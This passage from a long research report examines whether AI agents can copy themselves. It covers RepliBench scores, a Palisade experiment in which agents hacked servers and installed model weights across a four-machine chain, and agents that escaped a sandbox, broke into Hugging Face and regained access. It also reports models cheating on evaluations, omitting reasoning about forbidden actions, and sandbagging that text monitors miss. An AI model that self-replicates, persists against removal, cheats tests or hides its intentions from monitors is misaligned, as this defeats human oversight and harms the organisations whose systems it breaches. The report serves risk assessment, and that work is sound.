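If each copy can try k machines, it produces kp new copies on average. The line still dies out eventually if kp is 1 or less, but above 1 it has a chance of growing indefinitely. Take three tries at 50% each, which gives an average of 1.5 new copies. Let q be the chance that one copy's line dies out. For that to happen, each of the three tries must either fail or produce a copy whose own line dies out:

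q = (0.5 + 0.5q)³

The solution below 1 is q = √5 − 2, or about 24%. So a fairly unreliable agent would have about a three-in-four chance of starting a line that keeps growing, provided it never runs out of machines to try. This assumes the tries are independent, which favors the agent, since a mistake in one copy's setup could pass to all its descendants.

A recursive test therefore provides evidence about p, but not about how many suitable machines an agent could find. AISI gave this task family as its example of the later-stage tasks that were difficult for models in 2025.

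### Keeping a copy running

For persistence, an agent has to cope with restarts, faults and people trying to remove the copy, and each calls for different skills.

Restarts are the simplest to prepare for. A restart clears the machine's memory and stops every running program. The weights usually remain on the disk, but the model can't run until something starts its programs again. System administrators have standard ways to automate this. The agent also needs to save its notes, because a copy without its passwords and plans may run but not be much use. Some cloud companies rent machines cheaply on the condition that they can take them back at short notice. If they do, the agent may lose the disk as well.

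Faults are harder because an agent can't list them all in advance. The disk may fill up, a payment may fail, or the agent may get stuck repeating the same command. Small risks also add up, so a copy with a 99% chance of getting through each day has a 74% chance of lasting 30 days and less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. Copies could check on and repair one another, but those with the same setup are likely to share the same faults.

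An administrator who discovers one copy may close its account, change the passwords, warn the cloud company and use what they found to look for others. Spreading copies across several companies makes them harder to remove, but investigators can use the messages between copies to trace them. An agent could pass every test of restarts and faults and still have its copies removed by a competent security team within a day.

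AISI reported that models struggled to set up "robust and persistent agent deployments from scratch". "Robust" most naturally means able to survive restarts and faults, and "from scratch" means the agent had no working setup to start from. None of the five families in AISI's announcement includes human defenders, so this finding is weaker evidence about whether a copy could survive a determined attempt to remove it. AISI also saw models hand in incomplete work or end their runs early despite instructions not to, which is especially harmful when the task is to keep something running.

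### The scores from the third quarter of 2025

AISI's Trends Report gives the top model's score in each domain for the third quarter of 2025:

| RepliBench domain | Top model's score |
|---|---|
| Obtaining compute | 84% |
| Obtaining weights | 80% |
| Persistence | 70% |
| Replicating onto compute | 46% |

AISI concluded that the best models still struggled with the later stages, replicating onto compute and persisting there. The 46% score supports this better than the 70% score does, since a model that succeeds in seven out of ten attempts isn't struggling in the ordinary sense. However, AISI was describing five models, and the top score in a domain can be well ahead of the rest.

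These are average success rates, so they can't be compared directly with the pass@10 results from April. AISI doesn't name the models, and the top scores in different domains may come from different models.

Models may still fail against strong defences despite the 80% score for obtaining weights. For example, a model that always got past four levels of defence but never the fifth would score 80%. A developer with the fifth level in place would have little to worry about from that model. AISI said that models had improved only in controlled, simplified environments.

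AISI doesn't appear to have published newer scores for the four domains, so judging whether the weaknesses remain in late 2026 requires looking at other tests.

### Network attacks and weight theft in 2026

The most relevant evidence on weight theft comes from AISI's cyber ranges, the simulated networks described earlier. AISI uses them to measure whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack from start to finish. In 2025 the results were poor. AISI published results for the first three stages of a nine-stage range, testing each stage separately. Models were getting better at the easiest of the three but rarely completed the other two.

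In May 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed a 32-step simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Because the sample is small, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from about 31% to 83%. Even 31% would be impressive for a task this long. If the agent had only one try at each step and the steps were independent, it would need a success rate of about 98.4% per step to complete the whole attack 60% of the time. An agent that can notice its mistakes and try again could do this with a lower success rate per try.

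A thief inside an AI company's network would need similar skills, including moving between machines, collecting permissions and reaching protected data. The result therefore suggests that AISI's 2025 finding on weights is out of date, and it weakens the more general argument that models can do the parts of a long operation but can't put them together.

Mythos Preview's result on the range, called TLO, doesn't show that the model could steal its own weights. The range has no active defence, so nobody inside the network responds to the attack, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI similarly limited its finding about Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which it judged capable of attacking small, weakly defended business networks when someone instructs it to and gives it initial access. A leading AI company should be much better defended than those networks.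 The agent would also have to move a very large file out of the company's network, so a limit on outgoing data could stop it even if it had succeeded at every earlier stage.

### The Palisade experiment

The evidence on replicating onto compute is more direct. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) from the non-profit Palisade Research tested whether agents could break into a second machine and start a working model there. They gave each agent a target running a website with one deliberate security flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to get the machine's login details, copy over the weights and the agent program, and start the model. An attempt counted as a success if the new model answered requests.

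Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81%. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task. The number of runs that reached each stage shows where the improvement came from:

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the target | Copied the weights | Started the model server | New model answered |
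|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |

Opus 4 could already break into this target every time, so all of the improvement was in moving the weights and getting the model to work. In 2025, AISI had found models weakest at this kind of work. The samples are small, but the difference is very likely real, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's models improved too, from no successes in 47 runs for GPT-5 to 12 in 36 for GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 refused in another 46 runs.

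The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model. By the definition used here, they created successors rather than copies of themselves. Their results show that they can set up a model on a new machine, which is what this domain is about, but don't show whether they could steal their own weights.

The open-weight models did copy their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs without a refusal. Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies, much as AISI's recursive task does. They started Qwen3.6-27B once on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, the new copy copied itself to one in Finland, and that copy copied itself to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no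 human help after the first prompt. This shows that recursive copying can work, but one completed chain isn't enough to estimate how often it would.

Tests with the larger Qwen model give a better idea of the rates. It succeeded in 19% of attempts on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third group of targets, again excluding refusals. The targets had different flaws, so the decline may not mean that later copies were worse. At 9%, a copy would have to try at least 12 such machines to produce more than one new copy on average, and at 6% it would have to try at least 17. Refusals would raise those numbers, because a copy that refuses to continue makes no new copies. In the third round, the model refused in 327 of 421 runs.

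The task was also much easier than it would be on the internet. The researchers named the target in advance and gave it enough chips, memory and disk space to run the model. The target had no website firewall, no intrusion detection and no staff watching it. It also stored login details where the agent could find them after breaking into the website, which real websites rarely do. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers with suitable chips that an agent can reach and break into. They didn't test this, so the number of machines available to each copy, k in the earlier calculation, remains unknown.

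On the other hand, the researchers didn't tune their software or train the models for the task. They attribute most failures after the hacking stage to transfers that timed out or agents that ran out of room for text, rather than to a lack of ability. Better software would probably fix some of these problems, but an agent acting alone would have to write that software itself, so for now they are still failures of the agent.

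An earlier experiment suggests that results depend heavily on the starting conditions. According to Air and colleagues, Pan and colleagues (2025) reported a 70% success rate for a 32-billion-parameter model that already had access to the target machine. Around the same time, AISI found that stronger models struggled to replicate onto compute. Making one copy with access already supplied is a different task from making a copy that must then repeat the process.

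These results considerably weaken AISI's finding about starting copies. In 2025, even the best models often couldn't get a copy working on a new machine, but in 2026 a leading model usually could if the machine was suitable and easy to break into. The experts interviewed in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also accepted that the capability was real, but thought the study showed more about how AI hacking tools were developing than about AI escaping human control.

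These tests leave the finding about lasting deployments largely unchanged, because the researchers counted a run as a success as soon as the new model responded and ended the long chain after three copies. In most of the other chain tests, the researchers' own software restarted each copy from a saved image of the machine, so the copy didn't have to survive a restart by itself.

Air and colleagues argue that copies could spread faster than people could remove them. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. This comparison probably overstates the copies' advantage. The 10-day figure includes intruders who use very little of the victim's computing power, whereas a copy of a large model fills the memory of expensive chips that the owner presumably bought for something else. The owner might notice within hours that their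 own programs had stopped working, though a copy on a neglected machine could last much longer.

### Persistence in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also kept regaining access to OpenAI's systems. On 5 July, staff took a compromised software server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but within days agents found another way in. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 19 July agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. This didn't require keeping a program running on the server in the meantime.

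OpenAI's account of the break-in lists stolen credentials, private data and four private code repositories, but no model weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models. One of the private files the agents downloaded was 731 megabytes, and the weights in the Palisade experiment were about 160 times as large.

The incident is still evidence that agents have improved at some of the skills behind persistence. One agent built a system for sending commands to the machines it had compromised at Hugging Face. AISI's Command & Control task had given agents a specification for such a system, but this agent decided for itself to build one. OpenAI had also trained the main model involved to be highly persistent in its work. The models that gave up early in AISI's 2025 tests would probably not have got nearly as far.

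The agents' success against human defenders is harder to interpret. They survived only a partial clean-up in early July, by staff who hadn't understood how extensively the agents were communicating with one another. Once OpenAI understood more on 20 July, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts within hours and began rebuilding the affected systems. The agents also depended throughout on models running on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them by shutting those models down. It couldn't have done that to a copy running on its own weights elsewhere, and no published test has yet shown how long such a copy would last with people looking for it.

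## The rise in overall scores and how far to trust it

AISI's Trends Report combines scores from 11 of its 20 RepliBench evaluations into a single trend. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on these evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. Both were closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

The dates on the trend are the models' release dates. AISI didn't exist in early 2023, so it must have tested the model from that time some time after its release. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later version, so it may have understated the pace of improvement. This hardly matters for the early 2023 model, since an older version could have scored at most five points lower.

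### Which tasks the trend covers

The 11 evaluations cover all four domains, so accounts that apply the rise only to early-stage tasks, such as renting a computer, are wrong. The mistake probably comes from the next chart in the Trends Report, which breaks the scores down by domain and shows that models did best at obtaining compute. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* correctly gives the rise for the self-replication evaluations as a whole and mentions models' trouble with later stages separately.

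The misreading matters because it suggests that models made no progress on the later stages. An average below 5% leaves little room for a good score in any domain, so the top model's 46% on replicating onto compute in 2025 was very likely a large improvement too.

AISI describes the tasks in its summary charts as representative subsets of its full suite, but it doesn't list the 11 evaluations or explain why it left out the other nine. If a model averaged 60% on the 11, its average over all 20 could be anywhere from 33% to 78%, depending on how it did on the other nine.

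### Average success rates and pass@10

In April 2025, AISI reported that the best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families. This result is not directly comparable with the 60% figure from December. The April result counts the families in which the model's pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, was above 50%. The December figure is the share of all attempts that succeeded, averaged over tasks.

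Suppose a model has a 30% chance of success on each attempt at every task. Its average success rate is 30%, but its pass@10 is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, so it would score above 50% on all 20 families. Treating the 100% of families and the 30% average as successive scores on one scale would wrongly suggest that the model had got worse.

Converting one measure into the other requires the scores for individual tasks, because the result depends on whether a model's successes are spread evenly across tasks or concentrated in a few. Even if the April and December results used the same measure, they would cover different sets of evaluations.

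### The margin of error

The Trends Report explains how AISI calculates uncertainty. For each model, it first works out the success rate on each task, so three successes in ten attempts give 0.3. It then takes the standard deviation of these rates, which measures how much they vary from task to task, and divides it by the square root of the number of tasks:

standard error = standard deviation ÷ √(number of tasks)

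AISI doesn't publish the standard deviations, but an invented example shows how large the uncertainty could be. A model might always solve four of the 11 tasks, never solve one, and have success rates of 80%, 70%, 50%, 30%, 20% and 10% on the other six. Its average would be 60%, with a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points. Dividing that by the square root of 11 gives a standard error of about 12 points. With so few tasks, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.2 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 33% to 87%.

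The interval is wide because it estimates the model's average score across many tasks of this kind, and 11 tasks is a small sample. Scores from repeated runs of the same 11 tasks would vary much less. In this example, their standard error would be only about 3 points if the attempts are independent.

The rise from 2023 to 2025 is too large for either kind of uncertainty to explain. The gap between the two scores is at least 55 points. Even if the early model's standard error was 5 points, which is about as high as it could be with an average of 5%, the combined standard error of the two scores would be about 13 points.

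But AISI warns against reading too much into small differences in scores. If one model scored 62% and another 68%, you couldn't tell from these error bars which was better. You might be able to tell by comparing their results task by task, since both models attempted the same tasks, but AISI hasn't published the scores for each task.

What AISI counted as a task is also unclear. The caption to the trend calls the 11 evaluations "tasks", but each RepliBench family contains three or four individual tasks on average. If AISI used about 40 individual tasks in its formula, the standard error in the example would fall to about 6 points. That would probably be too low, because the formula treats every task as independent evidence. Tasks in the same family call for similar skills, so a model that is good at one is likely to be good at the others.

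### What outsiders can't check

AISI doesn't name the models or their developers because it wants to show general trends rather than rank companies. It also withholds the methods for high-risk tasks. This is easy to defend for RepliBench, since detailed instructions for testing whether an agent can steal weights would help someone trying to steal them.

But the secrecy means that outsiders can't repeat the tests. They also can't tell whether the two models above 60% came from different developers, or whether a model they use is as capable as either. A company deciding how well to guard a new model can see from the trend that the skills are generally improving, but it can't tell which of its competitors' models to compare its own with.

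It's also unclear whether AISI gave every model the same scaffold and the same limits on time and text. If newer models had a better scaffold, part of the rise would come from AISI's engineering rather than from better models.

Another set of tests in the Trends Report provides a partial check. On software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour, AISI found that the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% by mid-2025. The similar trend on different tasks makes it less likely that the RepliBench result is a quirk of 11 unusual evaluations. But AISI ran both sets of tests, so a flaw in its general approach could affect both.

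### Reasons the scores may be too low

The refusals, skipped steps and early stops that AISI saw in April 2025 may have lowered some of the scores. AISI doesn't say whether it left refusals out of the later averages, and leaving them out can raise a score considerably. In the Palisade experiment, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of the 36 runs in which it didn't refuse, or 33%. If its 46 refusals count as failures, the rate falls to 12 in 82, or 15%. The 15% rate is a better guide to what the model does when asked to replicate, and the 33% rate is a better guide to what it could do if someone removed its refusals.

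Testers may also fail to get the best performance out of a model that is trying, a task researchers call elicitation. AISI acknowledges that it often can't train a model further for a test, doesn't give it as much computing power as it could use, and doesn't always build a scaffold to suit it. In its cybersecurity tests, two weeks of work on the scaffold for one leading model raised its score by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved scaffold, the model also needed only about 13% as much text to reach a 25% success rate as it did with an unoptimised one. AISI hasn't published a similar comparison for RepliBench, but an agent setting up software on a remote machine could plausibly benefit just as much from better tools and more attempts to correct its mistakes.

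Poor elicitation lowers the scores, but its effect on the trend is less clear. If it lowered every model's score by a similar amount, the measured rise would be about right. The true rise would be steeper than the measured one if newer models have more ability that the tests didn't elicit, and shallower if AISI has got better at elicitation over the years.

A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that some models can do this when instructed to, subtly enough to be hard to catch. To check whether models also did it without instructions, AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests. AISI found no mention of an intention to underperform in the models' written reasoning, although a few models detected that they were in a test and behaved differently.

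Finding none in 2,700 transcripts would mean, with 95% confidence, that models state such an intention in fewer than about 0.1% of runs, but only if the monitor never missed a case and the transcripts were a random sample. Neither assumption is safe. AISI doesn't give the share of transcripts that came from RepliBench, and its experiments suggest that sandbagging would be particularly hard to detect on that benchmark. For small models, monitors that read only the text became less accurate as tasks got harder, while probes that examine a model's internal activity lost little accuracy. Both methods became less accurate on a more complex task in which a larger model used tools. The monitors had trouble telling deliberate failure from honest mistakes, which would be common on a difficult replication task.

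The search is still useful evidence that models in 2025 weren't openly planning to hide their abilities, and it makes sandbagging a less likely explanation for low scores than refusals or weak scaffolds. But it can't rule out that a model deliberately underperformed without writing down why.

### Reasons the scores may be too high

The trend follows the best model so far, and the highest of many scores is usually partly luck. If ten equally good models had scores with a standard error of 3 points each, the highest score would be about 4.6 points above their true ability on average. This is small compared with the rise, and it's reassuring that two models passed 60%, not just one.

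A more serious problem is that RepliBench's tasks are simplified. A model's score could understate what it can do on those tasks and still greatly overstate its chances of replicating itself on the real internet. AISI notes that delays, costs and the difficulty of connecting different systems may all make models perform worse in the real world than in the tests.

The weight such tests deserve is open to dispute. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of published research, covers both RepliBench and the experiment by Pan and colleagues in which a model copied itself to a machine it already had access to. The reviewers judged the 2025 RepliBench results to be weak evidence that current models cannot replicate autonomously, because the models fell short on some necessary skills. They judged Pan and colleagues' results to be weak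 evidence that current models can.

Both studies could be accurate, because RepliBench tests more skills while Pan and colleagues combined more of the steps. The reviewers point out that neither study showed a model replicating over a long period while finding its own resources and avoiding detection. A higher RepliBench score would weaken the reviewers' reason for counting the benchmark as evidence against replication, but it wouldn't show that a model can do all of this together.

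Models can also earn points by cheating. The best evidence comes from AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026). AISI counted a model as cheating if it took a shortcut by going outside the scope of a task or breaking a rule. The tasks were cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated system. AISI didn't prompt any of the models to cheat.

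AISI tested five models in 475 runs each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, and every one of them tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Share of runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
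| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked systems that weren't part of the exercise, or looked for the answer in the testing software. More capable models didn't cheat more often, and AISI thinks the rate depends largely on how a developer trains its model. AISI treats the rates as minimums because the automated monitor that identified the attempts may have missed some.

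These rates count attempts to cheat and don't measure how much cheating raises scores. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has raised them. If reviewers had missed all of it, and cheating had turned a failure into a success in 14.1% of RepliBench attempts, the highest rate in the study, a score of 60% would fall to about 46%, still far above 5%. The true effect could be quite different, because the models in the study are newer than those in the trend and did different tasks. But it would have to be about twice this 14-point drop to account for half of the rise.

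Other testers have had more trouble with cheating. CAISI has studied it in its own tests, and AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, checking for cheating can take so long that testers have no reliable result to publish when a developer is ready to release a model.

Cheating is also harder to interpret in a test of replication than in most other tests. In one of AISI's cybersecurity exercises, a mistake in the setup had made the task impossible. The model wrote a program, ran it on an outside internet service and used it to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against weaker security. If an agent did this during a RepliBench task, counting the attempt as a success would overstate its skill at that task, but counting it as a failure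 would ignore that the agent had found an outside computer and run its own program there, which is much of what a self-replicating agent has to do.

The study also makes the earlier search for sandbagging less reassuring, because that search depended on models writing down what they intended, and models often cheated without doing so. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of its cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cases. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, sometimes perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules.

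### No published scores for newer models

AISI planned to publish regular editions of the Trends Report, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also said it would become a regular publication. But AISI's blog listed no second edition by 26 October 2026. No RepliBench score for a model released after October 2025 appears to be public, though a developer could have published one with little notice in a system card, the long technical document that accompanies a new model.

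AISI may still be running the tests. Before the Trends Report, it mostly shared its results within government and with AI companies, so the lack of a public score isn't evidence that it has stopped. But without public scores, the trend leaves out all five models in the cheating study and the models that did best in the Palisade experiment.

Extending the trend is not a reliable way to fill the gap. The best score rose by at least 55 points in a little over two years, and at that pace it would reach 100% in early 2027. But AISI cautions that its report isn't a forecast, and progress on a fixed set of tasks often slows near the end, when only the hardest ones are left. For example, a model could quickly master every task except breaking through the strongest defences around a set of weights, and then stay just short of a perfect score for years.

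Still, the best models of late 2026 would very probably score well above 60%. In the Palisade experiment, newer models improved most at getting a copy to work on another machine. That was the weakest domain in 2025, so it had the most room to raise the average. AISI has reported that recent models exceeded its earlier trends on cybersecurity tasks.

If AISI publishes a new score, readers will need to know how much computing power the agents had. In 2026, AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing power changed how capable agents appeared and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. For example, a jump from 60% to 85% could come partly from letting the agents work for longer.

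## What US government testers have measured

No US government body appears to have published a measurement of self-replication. As of June 2026, NIST's list of CAISI news included model evaluations, guidance on statistics and agreements with other organisations, but no replication test. US testers have instead published scores for hacking and programming, skills an agent would need to replicate itself.

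The US government may have run such a test without publishing the results. In May 2026 CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that its agreements with developers allowed for testing in classified environments. It has published only some of these evaluations. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about testing.

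Replication doesn't seem to be a high priority for CAISI, from what is known of its priorities. OpenAI says the centre's tests of its models cover cyber, chemical-biological and "other national security-relevant domains", which could include replication, though the description doesn't mention it. The first benchmark from the centre's partnership with Scale AI has 600 chemistry questions, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

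### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

The federal government once asked AI developers, but not its own testers, for results on self-replication. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It required the Commerce Department to make companies report on their most powerful models. The reports had to include the results of red-teaming (a structured search for flaws and dangerous behaviour) on several subjects, including "the possibility for self-replication or propagation".

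Until Commerce set its own conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach 10²⁶, so only a company with thousands of chips could exceed that number.

The clause applied only to "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a company that had never tested for self-replication had nothing to report. It was also temporary. Once NIST had written guidance on red-teaming, companies would report results based on that guidance, which might not have covered self-replication. The reports went to the government, so the public wouldn't necessarily have learned what was in them.

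The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) describes a rule, proposed that September, that would have required leading developers to submit detailed reports, including red-teaming results. President Trump revoked the order four months later, on his first day in office. CIO Dive reports that this removed the requirement for companies to submit their safety tests.

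In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before they go to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government will use a classified process to decide which models the order covers, based on their cyber capabilities. A model that was good at setting up copies of itself but mediocre at hacking could therefore fall outside the order. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised the testing framework in August but hadn't released it.

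### The joint tests of 2024

The earliest published US results come from two tests that the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), CAISI's predecessor, ran with its British counterpart (UK AISI) in late 2024. The models are now long out of date, but later tests followed the same pattern. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four domains: biology, cyber, software and AI development, and how well the model's safeguards worked. They tested OpenAI's o1 in the first three. Self-replication was not a domain in either test.

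US AISI and UK AISI both had access to each model for a limited period before its release. They ran separate tests, which they called complementary, compared the results with those of older reference models, and gave the developer their findings before release.

The US institute tested models' cyber skills on 40 public challenges from hacking competitions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.5% of them, compared with 35% for the best reference model. US AISI and UK AISI reported in December that o1 solved 45%. The gap between Sonnet and o1 is only five challenges, which is weak evidence of how far apart the models were.

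To test software and AI development, the US institute asked agents to improve the quality or speed of a machine-learning model. A score of 0% meant no improvement, and 100% meant the best improvement humans had achieved. Sonnet averaged 57%, against 48% for the best reference model. In a separate test, o1 did about as well as the best reference model. These tasks are closer to replication than the hacking challenges, because agents have to get machine-learning software running and fix what goes wrong. But the agents worked on a machine the testers had prepared, and they didn't have to create another agent.

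### CAISI's evaluations since 2025

After its change of name in June 2025, CAISI turned much of its published work to Chinese models. It evaluated three from the company DeepSeek in September 2025, then Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking that November and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI published a table that also covers the earlier DeepSeek models and several American ones. Three of its benchmarks bear on replication:

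| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 73.5% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66.7% | 46.9% | 66.7% |
| gpt-oss (open-weight) | 42.2% | 49.5% | 42.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (open-weight) | 50.5% | 40.0% | 56.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (open-weight) | 36.7% | 40.0% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 (open-weight) | 36.0% | 35.5% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 (open-weight) | 26.7% | 16.7% | 25.4% |

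In CVE-Bench, an agent has to exploit a known software flaw in a server to cause a specified effect, such as creating a file or making the server stop responding. In each of Cybench's 40 competition challenges, the agent has to find a secret string of characters. In SWE-bench Verified, it has to fix real bugs in open-source programs.

CAISI was mainly interested in the gap between American and Chinese models, and it concluded that Kimi K2 Thinking still lagged behind the leading American ones. For replication, the comparison between open-weight models matters more, because an agent wouldn't have to steal them. The best Chinese open-weight score roughly doubled on both CVE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified in the ten months between DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's release of Kimi K2 Thinking in November.

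In July 2026 the British and American institutes worked together again to test Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. One test used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. An agent earns credit for each milestone on the way from crashing the program to making it run any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. But Kimi K3 didn't reach the final milestone on any flaw, while the best models reached it on 20 on average. Only that milestone would let an agent install its own programs on the target, so the 32% overstates how useful these skills would be for replication.

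The other test was TLO, short for "The Last Ones", the 32-step network attack described earlier. The simulated network has about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from about 2% to 40%.

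UK AISI and CAISI also placed Kimi K3 on a scale that combines results from different cyber tests. Gaining 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a 50% chance would become a 91% chance. The scale is convenient for tracking progress over time, but it is less useful for studying replication because it doesn't show which skill has improved. Kimi K3's position on it is also based only on ExploitBench.

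### How often agents cheated

Some of these scores include successes that agents got by cheating. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI used an AI tool to search the centre's past test transcripts and published their findings in November 2025. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it. For example, an agent might look up the answer or satisfy the automatic grader without solving the problem.

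Successful cheating was rare on two of the benchmarks. On Cybench, it occurred in 0.3% of attempts, in which GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 found solutions to the challenges online. On SWE-bench Verified, models looked up later versions of the code in 0.1% of attempts and tricked the grader in 0.2%. The rate on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench was 4.8%. People checked every case the tool found, but the tool may have missed others, so these rates are minimums. They also exclude failed attempts to cheat, which CAISI found were much more common. AISI's later study reported higher rates partly because it counted attempts to cheat.

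In one CVE-Bench task, the agent was supposed to use a particular flaw to trap a server in an endless loop. OpenAI's GPT-4o instead sent the server a constant stream of random data until it stopped responding, and the grader accepted this as a success. Claude Opus 4 was also among the models that got around the intended flaw in some tasks, but GPT-5 wasn't. The CVE-Bench cases matter most here because Opus 4's lead over GPT-5 on that benchmark is only about one percentage point, so cheating could explain all of it unless CAISI had already removed those runs.

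A replicating agent would gain nothing from this trick, because it needs the server to keep working. Some legitimate successes on CVE-Bench wouldn't help it either. An agent that crashes a server as the task intended has shown hacking skill, but it still has no access to the machine.

### How the US tests match RepliBench's domains

The published US tests overlap with parts of RepliBench, mostly through hacking and programming:

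| RepliBench domain | Closest published US tests | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | CVE-Bench, Cybench, ExploitBench, TLO | Finding a developer's weights and moving a very large file past its defences |
| Obtaining resources | The same tests, but only for taking over someone else's machine | Renting a machine, earning money, making payments and passing identity checks |
| Replicating onto compute | SWE-bench Verified, the machine-learning tasks of 2024 | Setting up a model and an agent on an unfamiliar machine |
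| Persistence | None directly | Surviving restarts, faults and people trying to remove the copy |

None of these tests requires an agent to open an account or prove its identity. The US results therefore can't show whether models have improved at the know-your-customer (KYC) check that every model tested in RepliBench failed in 2025.

The tests cover persistence almost as poorly. TLO shows that an agent can keep working towards a goal through many steps, which would help it maintain a copy of itself. But TLO doesn't penalize agents for setting off security alerts, so an agent that made no effort to hide could get a perfect score. On a real network, that agent might lose its access the same day.

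### How well the scores predict replication

The Palisade experiment included two of the models in CAISI's table, which allows a rough check of whether the US scores reflect a model's ability to replicate. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 had the two highest scores on both CVE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, but in the Palisade experiment Opus 4 rarely got a working model onto a second machine, and GPT-5 never did. Using the US scores to estimate the ability to replicate would have greatly overstated it for both models.

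Where Opus 4 failed helps explain the mismatch. It could break into the target, as its CVE-Bench score might suggest, but it usually failed to copy the weights. Fixing bugs in SWE-bench Verified doesn't prepare an agent for this, because the agent edits an existing program in a working environment and never has to manage a long file transfer or find out why a model won't start on an unfamiliar machine. Two models are a small sample, and a better agent program might have raised their results in the Palisade tests, but the gap is large enough to show that strong hacking and programming scores don't guarantee that a model can set up copies.

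Low scores can be more informative than high ones, at least on software tests. A model that can rarely fix a bug when given the code probably can't install and repair a complete agent by itself. A low hacking score is less reassuring, because an agent may not need to hack anything to replicate itself. Kimi K3 failed to take over a browser, for example, but that wouldn't prevent it from renting a server.

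The institutes could test something much closer to replication with the tools they already have. For example, they could put a file of model weights inside a network like TLO, limit how much data can leave, and provide a second machine with suitable chips. They could then ask the agent to start a working model on the second machine, and check whether it was still running a week later while a security team looked for it.

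## How the institutes described the overall risk

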